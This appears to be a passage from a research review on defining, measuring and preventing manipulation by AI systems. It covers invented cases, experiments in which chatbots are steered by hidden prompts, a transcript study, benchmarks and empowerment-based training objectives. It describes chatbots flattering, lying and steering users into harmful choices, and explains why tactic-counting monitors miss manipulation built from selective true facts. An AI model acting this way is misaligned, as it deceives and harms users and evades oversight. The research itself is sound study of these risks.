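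- *Informed endorsement*: Tarsney's definition, in which the system tends to lead people to choices they would consider worse if they had full information and time.

In the first two columns, an influence counts as hidden if the person doesn't realise how it is working on their mind.

| Case | As-if intent | Hidden influence | Benefit and cause | Inaction baseline | Informed endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
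| A maths tutor trained to change pupils' beliefs about maths chooses their exercises | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A user asks a video app to improve his sleep, and it shows him duller videos late at night without his noticing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model trained only to predict text reproduces a con artist's pitch on one occasion, and a reader sends money | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
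| A recommender gets a viewer to start a long series, which he finishes only because of the hours he has put in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot trained on approval praises a weak poem, and the poet sees through it but gives a thumbs-up | No | No | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| An openly labelled advertisement sets pictures of a car to cheerful music, and a viewer buys the car | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends |
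| A payroll assistant sets a default savings rate that suits employees, who leave it alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| A companion app openly makes a user feel guilty for saying goodnight, and she stays up when she should sleep | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A travel chatbot rewarded for selling train tickets recites real plane crashes, and a traveller cancels a flight he would have been right to take | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
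| A shop's chatbot rewarded for short chats falsely says it doesn't know a phone number, and the customer finds it online | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Changes of every kind

The maths tutor counts as manipulative only under the inaction baseline, because that definition has no condition about what kind of change occurs or how it comes about. One repair would be to count changes only in states that the designers consider delicate, as Farquhar and colleagues do when they remove incentives. The list of delicate states might include a pupil's self-esteem, but it would not include her beliefs about fractions. However, someone has to draw up the list, and Carroll and colleagues see no easy way to separate the parts of a person that a system may influence from those it may not. The list would also differ between products, since a good history tutor will probably change some of its pupils'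 political beliefs.

The same definition has two problems in the savings rate case. First, the payroll form has to start with some number in the box, so it is unclear what would count as doing nothing. Second, the default may change how much people save without changing their beliefs, preferences or moods, and then there is no influence under the definition. Comparing people's choices as well as their states of mind would fix the second problem, but a navigation app would then count as manipulating every driver who took a different road because of it.

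### Who benefits from the con artist's pitch

Kenton and colleagues' benefit condition excludes the con artist's pitch. Training rewarded the model for predicting text, so it gains nothing when the reader pays, and they would class the reply as an error. Carroll and colleagues object that when a model imitates manipulative text from the internet, the problem comes from the training data, so anyone who looks only at the objective will miss it.

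Dropping the condition would make the pitch manipulative, but it would also make any honest mistake manipulative if it gave someone a false belief and affected what they did. Kenton and colleagues want to keep errors separate because errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never eliminate them all. Developers control what benefits a system, so they have some hope of removing manipulation that the objective rewards. A developer could instead keep the condition and try to remove manipulative passages from the training data, though Carroll and colleagues warn that these can be too subtle to filter out.

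The model also does not count as manipulative under the as-if definition, but only because it produced the pitch once, like the lookup table that influences one person in one situation. The single pitch counts as manipulation in the hidden-influence column because that column leaves out intent. If the column included Susser and colleagues' requirement that the manipulator act intentionally, the pitch would presumably not count there either.

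### Influence the person can see

The first two definitions require covertness, so they don't count the flattering chatbot or the companion app as manipulative. The poet knows that the chatbot praises everyone, and the companion's user knows what the plea is for. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers both, provided that the poet's pleasure is greater than her poem deserves and the user's guilt is unwarranted. Kenton and colleagues were particularly worried about cases like the poet's, in which a system gets people to give it better feedback without being more useful to them. Researchers call this feedback tampering.

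Deleting the covertness condition from the as-if definition would bring in both cases, but also the maths tutor, which openly and systematically tries to change its pupils. Another condition would have to replace it, and the obvious candidate is a list of bad ways to influence someone, like the one Kenton and colleagues use. The definition would then raise all the disputes about which emotions are appropriate that the covertness condition avoids.

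Under the informed-endorsement definition, whether the chatbot manipulated the poet depends on what she would think of her thumbs-up. She might decide that a pleasant reply deserves one, or she might regret it if she learned that thumbs-up ratings train later versions of the chatbot to flatter more. Different poets could give either answer, so the verdict would have to rest on how most of them respond.

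The advertisement's label tells viewers who is addressing them and why, but not how the music affects them. According to Cohen, advertisements can work even when everything in them is accurate, because people who keep hearing a product's name with cheerful music come to like the product and then form unfounded beliefs about it. If an influence is open whenever viewers know its aim, the first two definitions do not count the advertisement as manipulation. If viewers must also understand its effect on them, the definitions count it and most other advertising as manipulation, even with the usual kind of label.

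Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the advertisement is manipulative if the system that made it earns a reward for sales, because the music influences the viewer without giving him any reason to buy. To deny this, one would have to accept that enjoying a tune is a good enough reason to choose a car. Under Tarsney's definition, the advertisement is manipulative if it leads people to buy a worse car than they would have bought without it, and not if it leads them to a better one, regardless of how the music influences them.

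### Good results by hidden means

Tarsney's definition doesn't count the video app or the savings rate as manipulation, because the sleepy user and the employees would both endorse the outcome. The first three definitions do, because boredom and inertia affect what people do without their thinking about it.

A clause about consent could reverse those verdicts for the video app, because this user asked for help with his sleep. But the clause would need limits, or a company could put a line about "personalised engagement" in its terms of service and claim that viewers had agreed to the long series. The clause would not change the verdict on the payroll assistant, because the employees never asked anyone to raise their savings. Clearing the assistant as well would require definitions that allow approval after the fact or count only influence that leaves people worse off, but that would also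 clear a chatbot that lied to people for their own good.

Someone who thinks the duller videos are manipulative could instead add a condition about method to Tarsney's definition. Applying the definition would then require judging which methods are acceptable, which is the kind of outside judgement Tarsney wanted to avoid.

### The lie about the phone number

The shop's chatbot behaves like Smith. It lies only to make the customer go away, and she reasons correctly from what it tells her. Cohen would presumably say that it deceives her without manipulating her. But the lie counts as manipulation under the first four definitions, because she doesn't know about it, it shortens the chat, and it leaves her with a false belief.

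Tarsney's definition leads to the same answer as Cohen's, but for a different reason. The customer looks the number up online, as she would have done if the chatbot had said nothing, so the lie has not led her to a worse choice. The lie is still deceptive about whether the chatbot knew the number, as long as information available to the chatbot counts as available under the definition. If she had given up and kept a faulty kettle, the same lie would be manipulative under Tarsney's definition. Cohen's verdict would probably stay the same, because it depends on how the lie works and not on what the customer does next.

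Kenton and colleagues could reach Cohen's verdict by removing false beliefs from their list of faulty mental states. The lie about the phone number would then count as deception but not manipulation. The same would be true if a chatbot told a woman that it was a police officer and needed her to withdraw her savings, and she did so only because she believed it.

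## Measuring manipulation in conversations with language models

Short invented cases specify the system's reward, what the person knew and why they acted as they did. A developer with a million transcripts rarely has that information and needs a measurable proxy. Researchers mostly measure *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy*, which is how far those tactics change what people believe or do.

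A model can use manipulative tactics often but rarely succeed with them, or the reverse. Suppose one chatbot uses guilt trips or similar tactics in 300 of every 1,000 conversations, but so clumsily that only 1 in 100 of those users gives in. A second chatbot uses them in just 20 of every 1,000 conversations, but at well-chosen moments, and 1 in 4 of those users gives in. The first chatbot successfully manipulates 3 people per 1,000 conversations and the second manipulates 5, so a developer who counted only tactics would fix the wrong one first. Counting only changed minds can also mislead, because a chatbot may change many minds by giving people good reasons.

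### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both quantities for Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States (3,749), the United Kingdom (3,590) and India (2,762). Because the researchers define manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning, they use the rate of tactics as a proxy for process harm. Their proxy for outcome harm is change in belief and behaviour, which they call "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes caused by good arguments as well as by manipulation.

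Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the public policy experiments, they might be asked whether police should use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary 1,000 dollars or pounds (100,000 rupees in India) between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictional food supplements, one stronger and one safer.

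The researchers then randomly split participants into three groups. The first talked to Gemini under *explicit steering*, in which a hidden prompt gave the model a goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. The second talked to it under *non-explicit steering*, in which the prompt also set a hidden goal but did not ask for manipulative tactics and told the model not to deceive anyone or make things up. The third read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

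Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a belief as *flipped* if the person crossed the midpoint to the side that the chatbot or the cards favoured, and as *strengthened* if someone who had started on that side, or exactly in the middle, moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. Participants could also act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The table gives the share of people in each group, calculated from the published counts.

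| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
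| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make effects look larger than they are. Under explicit steering, 316 people strengthened their belief about the funds and 328 did not, odds of 0.96. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, odds of 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76, the largest in the study, but the share of people who strengthened their belief was only about three times as high under explicit steering as with the cards.

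The effects were largest in finance, but it is hard to say how much of them was manipulation. The researchers suggest that talking to the chatbot may have helped people engage with the technical details more than the cards did. If so, some participants changed their allocation because they understood the funds better. The bonus is also ambiguous because participants invested it in whatever strategy they had chosen, so those who resisted the chatbot and trusted their own judgement are counted the same as those who followed its suggestion.

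On health topics, the chatbot given only a hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The researchers think this may reflect the model's built-in caution about medical topics. The health cards also worked unusually well, perhaps because they were written as reviews from other users.

Results from India differed significantly from the British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American results differed from each other in only five. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign, donate or pay. An evaluation that measured only beliefs would have ranked the countries differently from one that measured only actions.

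### More tactics, hardly any more changed minds

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics taken from the mechanism-based account by El-Sayed and colleagues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group of people, making someone doubt those around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Propensity is the share of all replies that contain at least one tactic.

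Gemini used manipulative tactics at a rate of 8.8% under non-explicit steering, when it had only a goal to pursue, and 30.3% under explicit steering, when it was told to use them. The share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could easily be chance. With about 500 people in each of these groups, the experiment could have missed a true difference of several percentage points, but not one proportional to the increase in tactics.

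People were less likely to come round to the chatbot's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned a group or sowed doubt about others. These correlations are weak evidence about which tactics work, because the researchers randomized the prompts but not the tactics. A chatbot may well appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The researchers also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some may be flukes.

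Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity and efficacy need separate tests. Their evidence is good for policy but weaker for health and finance, because they counted tactics only in the policy experiments. Explicit steering raised the share of flipped beliefs in health from 41% to 55%, and the share of strengthened beliefs in finance from 42% to 49%. Extra tactics may have caused these increases.

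Participants in the policy experiments rated the chatbot almost equally helpful whether or not its prompt told it to manipulate them (4.24 and 4.25 out of 5). They rated the version told to manipulate them only slightly less balanced (3.50 against 3.70). A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would not have detected the manipulation.

### When one option is the wrong one

These experiments provide little evidence about whether people were harmed, because someone who comes to prefer high-speed rail to local buses is not obviously worse off. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people choices designed so that one option was better than the others. They randomly assigned 233 participants to either financial or emotional decisions and to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4o.

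Each participant worked through three scenarios. In one, a user wants a fitness tracker and has a limited budget. The best option meets the user's needs. Another looks like a scam, a third costs too much and has features the user doesn't need, and a fourth is cheap to buy but requires a subscription that eventually exceeds the budget. In the emotional scenarios, such as a quarrel with a close friend, the best option is to deal actively with the problem, and the others are to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to the chatbot for at least ten turns.

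The neutral chatbot was instructed to act in the user's interest. The manipulative chatbot had a hidden target, which was one of the three harmful options. Its prompt set a reward of 100 points for getting the user to choose the target, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best option. The third chatbot had the same instructions as the manipulative one, plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

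| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful financial switches, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the manipulative one. With those figures, the gap would be about 27 percentage points instead of 33, which is still large.

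The list of strategies made no detectable difference to these switches. Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that a hidden objective alone is enough to do harm is too strong, because even the prompt without the list told the chatbot to consider the vulnerabilities associated with the user's personality and pick a strategy accordingly. The chatbot also had the results of a personality test. The comparison does suggest that anyone who wants a manipulative chatbot can leave the choice of tactics to the model.

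Most participants thought the manipulative chatbots were helpful, from 75.6% to 86.8% depending on the group. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those who used the manipulative chatbot and 28.9% of those who used the chatbot with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% did so with either chatbot. The researchers did not ask about motives, so these figures probably understate how many people noticed such signs.

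Many participants switched to harmful options even after talking with the neutral chatbot. Sabour and colleagues attribute this to possible biases in the model, but participants may also have disagreed with the researchers about what was best. Someone might reasonably prefer a low price now and a subscription later, or think that venting about a friend does no harm. The researchers judged choices by their own standard and didn't ask participants what they would endorse with full information and time to think.

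### What turns up in ordinary use

Experiments can show what a model is able to do to people, but not how often similar things happen outside experiments. To find out, Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Language models analyzed the conversations and wrote anonymous summaries, so the researchers did not see the conversations themselves.

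Sharma and colleagues study *situational disempowerment*. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort his beliefs by telling him that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort his value judgement by pressing him to put economic needs first when he cares more about the wildlife. If he asked it to write his public comment, it could distort his action by writing something he doesn't agree with.

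A person's values are seldom clear from transcripts, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. For beliefs, the potential is mild when the AI leaves a wrong statistic uncorrected, moderate when it validates a questionable belief, and severe when it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. For values and actions, the level depends on how much judgement the user leaves to the AI. Occasionally asking for a view on a moral question is mild, and trusting only Claude's ethical guidance is severe. Anthropic describes severe cases as those where the AI's role is so extensive that it compromises the user's own judgement.

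Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was still above 1 in 10,000. With moderate cases included, actions were the most common category. The researchers analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, 7,883 for value judgements and 13,172 for actions, which suggests rates of at least 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.9%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

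When a behaviour is this rare, small errors in classification matter. A rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the process wrongly flagged one conversation in 3,000, about 500 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier with human raters on a four-level scale, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test, since random ratings would pass it more than 60% of the time and a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. The researchers warn against reading their rates as precise estimates.

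They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They found none for value judgements. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later came back to say "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and tell it.

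Users' ratings help identify only some of these cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements got far fewer thumbs-up than average, presumably because the users regretted what had happened. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief got more thumbs-up than average. People who have come to believe something false usually don't know it, so a company can't expect them to complain.

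Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, and found that moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise came soon after the release of two new Claude models but built up over months, so the models can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would leave a larger share of troubling conversations among those they rated.

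Much of what the study counts would not be manipulation on most definitions. In the belief cases, users typically sought confirmation, got it and built on it, and in the action cases they asked for a script. A woman who asks Claude to write a break-up message and sends it unchanged has handed over an important decision, but nobody has tricked or pressured her. The study is better read as showing where manipulation could do the most damage, since people who let a chatbot choose their words would presumably be easy to steer.

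### Letting another model read the transcripts

No research team could read 1.5 million conversations, so transcript studies rely on language models to judge them. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly than most. It matched the labels given by experts in manipulation and persuasion on 94.8% of a set of clear examples.

They then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it contained many borderline cases and no obviously innocent ones. On this set, the updated judge matched the labels of ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time. When the judge found a tactic, the raters agreed in 69.9% of cases.

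Experts also labelled a small number of the hard cases. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the experts agreed more with the judge, but 0.15 is very low. There may be no settled human opinion on borderline replies for a judge to match.

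In the same study, the researchers also used a language model to simulate participants with varying expertise and resistance to the chatbot's suggestions, and ran the judge over the resulting dialogues. The judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 1.9% when the chatbot only had to help the simulated participant decide. The prompts ranked in the same order as with real people, but the rates were more than twice as high. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

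Benchmarks apply this kind of scoring to many models, usually with fixed prompts or simulated users. DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. Other benchmarks score how well a chatbot supports its users' agency. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports results from APE, a benchmark of how often models try to persuade someone of a particular belief.

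In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two versions of Gemini attempted persuasion nearly every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. On topics that nearly everyone would call harmful, even the most cautious of the four tried in about a quarter of cases. In a later round, that rate had fallen close to zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 but had risen for Gemini 3 Pro.

The improvement shows that developers can change this behaviour within months. But an attempt rate does not measure whether the attempts were manipulative or would have worked. An honest argument for a wealth tax would count as an attempt to persuade on a controversial topic, and so would a message that frightened people into supporting the tax.

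### What each measure takes for granted

Every one of these methods tests some conditions of a definition and supplies or ignores the rest.

| Measure | What it tests | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic rate (Akbulut and colleagues) | Interference with reasoning, judged from the wording | Assumes the listed tactics do interfere with reasoning; the prompt supplies the hidden aim |
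| Change in belief or behaviour (Akbulut and colleagues) | Whether people change more than they do after reading cards | Assumes the change is a sign of manipulation and harm |
| Switch to a harmful option (Sabour and colleagues) | Harm to interests, in an imaginary choice | The prompt supplies the incentive and the hidden aim; the researchers decide what is harmful |
| Potential for distortion (Sharma and colleagues) | Risk to accurate beliefs and to autonomy | Leaves out incentive, intent and covertness |
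| Attempt rate (*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*) | Whether the model tries to change a belief | Leaves out method, awareness and effect |

None of the measures tests whether training gave the model an incentive to change people. In the two experiments, the model manipulates because a prompt gives it a goal. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to manipulate without being given such a goal, and a test that supplies one would not reveal whether a model has learned to do that.

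Propensity and efficacy are both poor at capturing manipulation that relies on accurate facts. Research cited by Akbulut and colleagues found that political persuasion by chatbots depended mainly on how much factual material their replies contained, rather than on personalisation or model size. A chatbot with a hidden goal can therefore do much of its persuading with true statements. If it lists five real drawbacks of a railway and none of the benefits, the judge may find no tactic at all, even though the reader gets a lopsided view. The list may well be deceptive by Tarsney's definition, but if the reader changes sides, she counts towards efficacy whether she was misled or the five drawbacks really were decisive and she was right to change.

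Adding a group that talks to a well-informed chatbot with no goal could help separate these cases. If the goal-driven chatbot caused more change than this one, the difference would be harder to explain as learning. Sabour and colleagues included such a group, but the Google DeepMind experiments compared their chatbots only with one-sided cards.

Other tactics cannot be detected from the text alone. A recommendation for a sponsored book reads like an honest one, so a judge would need to know who paid for the recommendation. To catch a false booking confirmation, the judge would need the booking system's records. It also cannot always tell from a transcript whether an appeal to guilt is fair.

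Researchers can also tune a chatbot's prompt to make its manipulation more or less obvious, which partly determines how much influence they measure. In a pilot for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 12 volunteers talked to an early version of its manipulative chatbot and often recognized the manipulation without help. The researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main study, which was sensible for testing a warning system.

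The participants are also a limitation. They know that they are in a study, and in the Google DeepMind experiments the most they could lose was a bonus of a few pounds or dollars. Sabour and colleagues screened out people with reported mental or physical health conditions, as ethics required, and so excluded some of those whom a manipulative chatbot might hurt most. It isn't clear which way these limitations bias the results. People may follow a chatbot's advice more readily when nothing is at stake, but an experiment lasting one session can't detect influence that builds over months. The stakes are real in conversations outside the lab, but researchers who study them have no control group and can't see what people do after the conversation ends.

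### A threshold for release

Developers have begun to use these measurements when deciding what to release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Harmful manipulation is one of three areas of misuse with such a level, along with cyber attacks and weapons, including biological ones. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the previous version described models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) called the manipulation level exploratory when it announced the study by Akbulut and colleagues.

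The company tests a new frontier model before its first external release. It sets an *alert threshold* that a model should reach before the critical level. If a model crosses this threshold, the company assesses it more closely, and this usually leads to tighter security or to safeguards such as further safety training and monitoring. If the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels for less extreme risks, but not for manipulation.

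How much change counts as "substantial" is a matter of judgement, and that judgement matters because the effects in the experiments on Gemini 3 Pro varied widely. The odds ratio was 4.76 for strengthened beliefs about investments and 1.25 for donations to a political cause, and the effect on donations was not statistically significant. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

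The framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do. If those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, the company may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. This comparison has the same weakness as using a rival's recommender as the baseline for influence.

Since the level concerns misuse, it fits a political operative who prompts a model to frighten voters better than it fits a companion app that has learned to plead with users. The explicit steering condition is relevant to the operative because it tests what a model can achieve when told to manipulate, but the important question about the app is what the model does without that instruction. The framework has separate levels for misalignment, but they concern stealth, situational awareness and a model's ability to do AI research.

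Models also change faster than anyone can run experiments of this size. Akbulut and colleagues published their study of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and by October Google DeepMind had issued its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). For later versions of a model it has already assessed, the framework allows lighter checks, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model remains below a critical level. Automated checks of manipulation mostly measure propensity, because measuring efficacy requires human participants. In the policy experiments, a threefold difference in propensity came with almost no difference in efficacy, so a benchmark result showing low propensity would be weak evidence that a new version had not become better at changing minds.

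## Objectives that protect human agency

A developer can train a system to preserve people's agency, meaning their capacity to shape their future by acting, instead of listing tactics that the system must avoid. The system would not need to recognise manipulation if manipulating someone always lowered the measure of agency used in training. The usual candidate for that measure is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005 to motivate artificial agents that have no particular task.

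### Four doors

Empowerment is the maximum information that a person's actions can carry about what happens later:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*).

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is what the person does and *S*′ is the situation that follows. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *S*′. The maximum covers every way of choosing among the available actions, including ones this person would never use.

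Suppose a woman has to leave a hallway by one of four doors, each leading to a different room. If she picks at random, an onlooker has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which room she will enter. Learning which door she took removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If someone locks two of the doors, it falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

If all four doors stay open but a chatbot persuades her never to want two of the rooms, she could still walk into them, so her empowerment is still 2 bits. A system trained to keep her empowerment high would receive no penalty for persuading her.

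The number also doesn't measure whether she can use her control. If someone secretly swapped the signs on the doors, each door would still lead to a different room, but she would keep ending up in the wrong one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes a similar point about mutual information, which can stay the same after a relabelling that reduces the decoder's success rate to zero.

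### Helping without guessing the goal

Empowerment appeals to people who build assistants because it avoids guessing what someone wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds a weighted estimate of the human's empowerment to the assistant's reward. The researchers tested this on a grid where a simulated person was surrounded by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The assistant that maximised empowerment got the person to the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements took about 2.6 steps when it had to choose between two possible goals, one of which was right. When every square was a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time. Sometimes it put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues.

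Twenty people also played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot that could override their controls. Empowerment was too slow to compute, so Du and colleagues gave the copilot a bonus for reaching positions from which random moves led to widely scattered outcomes. Players landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% with a copilot trained without the bonus. The bonus made the craft steadier, but when it was weighted too heavily, the copilot ignored the player's input and hovered, presumably because landing ends all other options.

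*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the maximum with *effective empowerment*, the information that a person's actions carry given how the person actually behaves. The method learns to predict later situations both with and without knowing the person's latest action, and the assistant gets more reward when knowing the action improves the prediction more. In a cramped kitchen in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the assistant earned an average reward of 91, compared with 69 for one that acted randomly, 39 for one that inferred the player's reward and 5 for *AvE*. It also came first in the other two kitchens. The "human" cook in these tests was a program trained to imitate players.

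Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment puts a lower bound on people's average reward. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, so it guarantees little for a particular person with particular wants. A fifth door leading to a broom cupboard would raise the woman's empowerment from 2 to about 2.3 bits, exactly as a door to the garden would. An assistant could ignore the cupboard only by guessing what she wants. Myers and colleagues also point out that having a child limits a family's choice of holidays, but that an assistant should not stop people from having children for that reason.

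Effective empowerment does at least respond to the persuasive chatbot. If the woman used to take all four doors equally often and now splits her choices evenly between two, it falls from 2 bits to 1. But effective empowerment is zero if she always takes the same door because she knows what she wants, so an assistant rewarded for increasing it could raise its reward by making her indecisive.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. They took programs that people had written, cut each one off at a random point, and trained the assistant to continue only as long as the text was predictable to a language model. The assistant therefore writes the routine parts and stops where the program could go several ways. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted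 its suggestions 31% more often. In simulations, a programmer using the assistant succeeded on hard problems nearly three times as often as one using an assistant trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

This method treats predictable text as unimportant, which is reasonable for code. But in a letter to an estranged brother, the apology may be both the most predictable sentence and the one the writer most needs to decide on. Coding is also an easy place to protect agency, since Sharma and colleagues rarely found potential for distortion in conversations about software.

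### When a system does what people intend

An *intent-aligned* system tries to do what people want it to do. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that such systems will reduce human agency, because simplifying people's wishes may take less work than fulfilling them. People might not notice, since feeling in control is unreliable evidence of being in control.

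Their simulation has a person choose 10,000 times among four options with the same long-run reward. The value the person places on each option drifts at random, and the person generally keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI system that recommends the option it expects the person to value most and slightly raises that option's value. Each nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ends up choosing one option almost every time. Random changes tend to cancel out, while the nudges keep favouring whichever option is already ahead. When the AI system knows only the person's original values, the person's choices still narrow, but more slowly.

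Mitelut and colleagues call this outcome necessary. The simulation can't show that, because it assumes that recommending something makes people value it more and includes nothing to counteract that effect, such as friends, boredom or bad experiences.

They propose instead that the system maximise expected human approval plus a separate term for agency. Let *f*(*g*) be the value of a goal *g* for a person's long-term well-being, taking into account how able the person is to reach it. Agency is the sum of *f* over all the person's goals. The formula multiplies the new value of any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor, ζ, to keep gains on one goal from offsetting the loss of another.

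As written, the penalty disappears when a goal is lost completely. Suppose a man's music and his friendships are worth 5 points each, and a system's advice would raise the music to 12 and end the friendships. The sum is 12 + ζ × 0 = 12 for any ζ, so the advice still scores higher than the original 10. Subtracting a multiple of the loss would work better. With a multiple of 2, the advice scores 12 − 2 × 5 = 2, which is below 10, so the system should not give it.

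Someone also has to supply *f*, which means deciding what is good for people. Tarsney wanted to keep that judgement out of AI systems. Mitelut and colleagues would extend the sum to everyone an action affects. Since nobody could compute that, they suggest checking actions against basic human rights instead.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the goals a person could achieve. If *p*(*g*) is the probability that a person would reach goal *g* if they had it, their power in bits is

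*W* = log₂ Σ *p*(*g*)²,

where the sum covers all possible goals. The woman with four open doors again has 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. If she had only two doors, and each led at random to one of two rooms, every room would have a probability of ½ and her power would be log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The system needs a model of how the world works and of how people would pursue each possible goal, including their habits, mistakes and expectations of one another, but it does not try to learn which goals they actually have. Because people make mistakes, giving them more options can leave them with less power. For a fairly error-prone person in this model, about six options is best. The person then picks the right one about 60% of the time and has 1.1 bits of power. With twenty options, that chance falls to 28% and the power to 0.6 bits.

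With several people, the objective is to keep the sum of their 2^(−*W*) terms low. Two people with *W* = 1 bit each contribute ½ + ½ = 1. If the system takes away one person's last choice, that person's term rises to 1, and the sum stays above 1 however much the other person gains.

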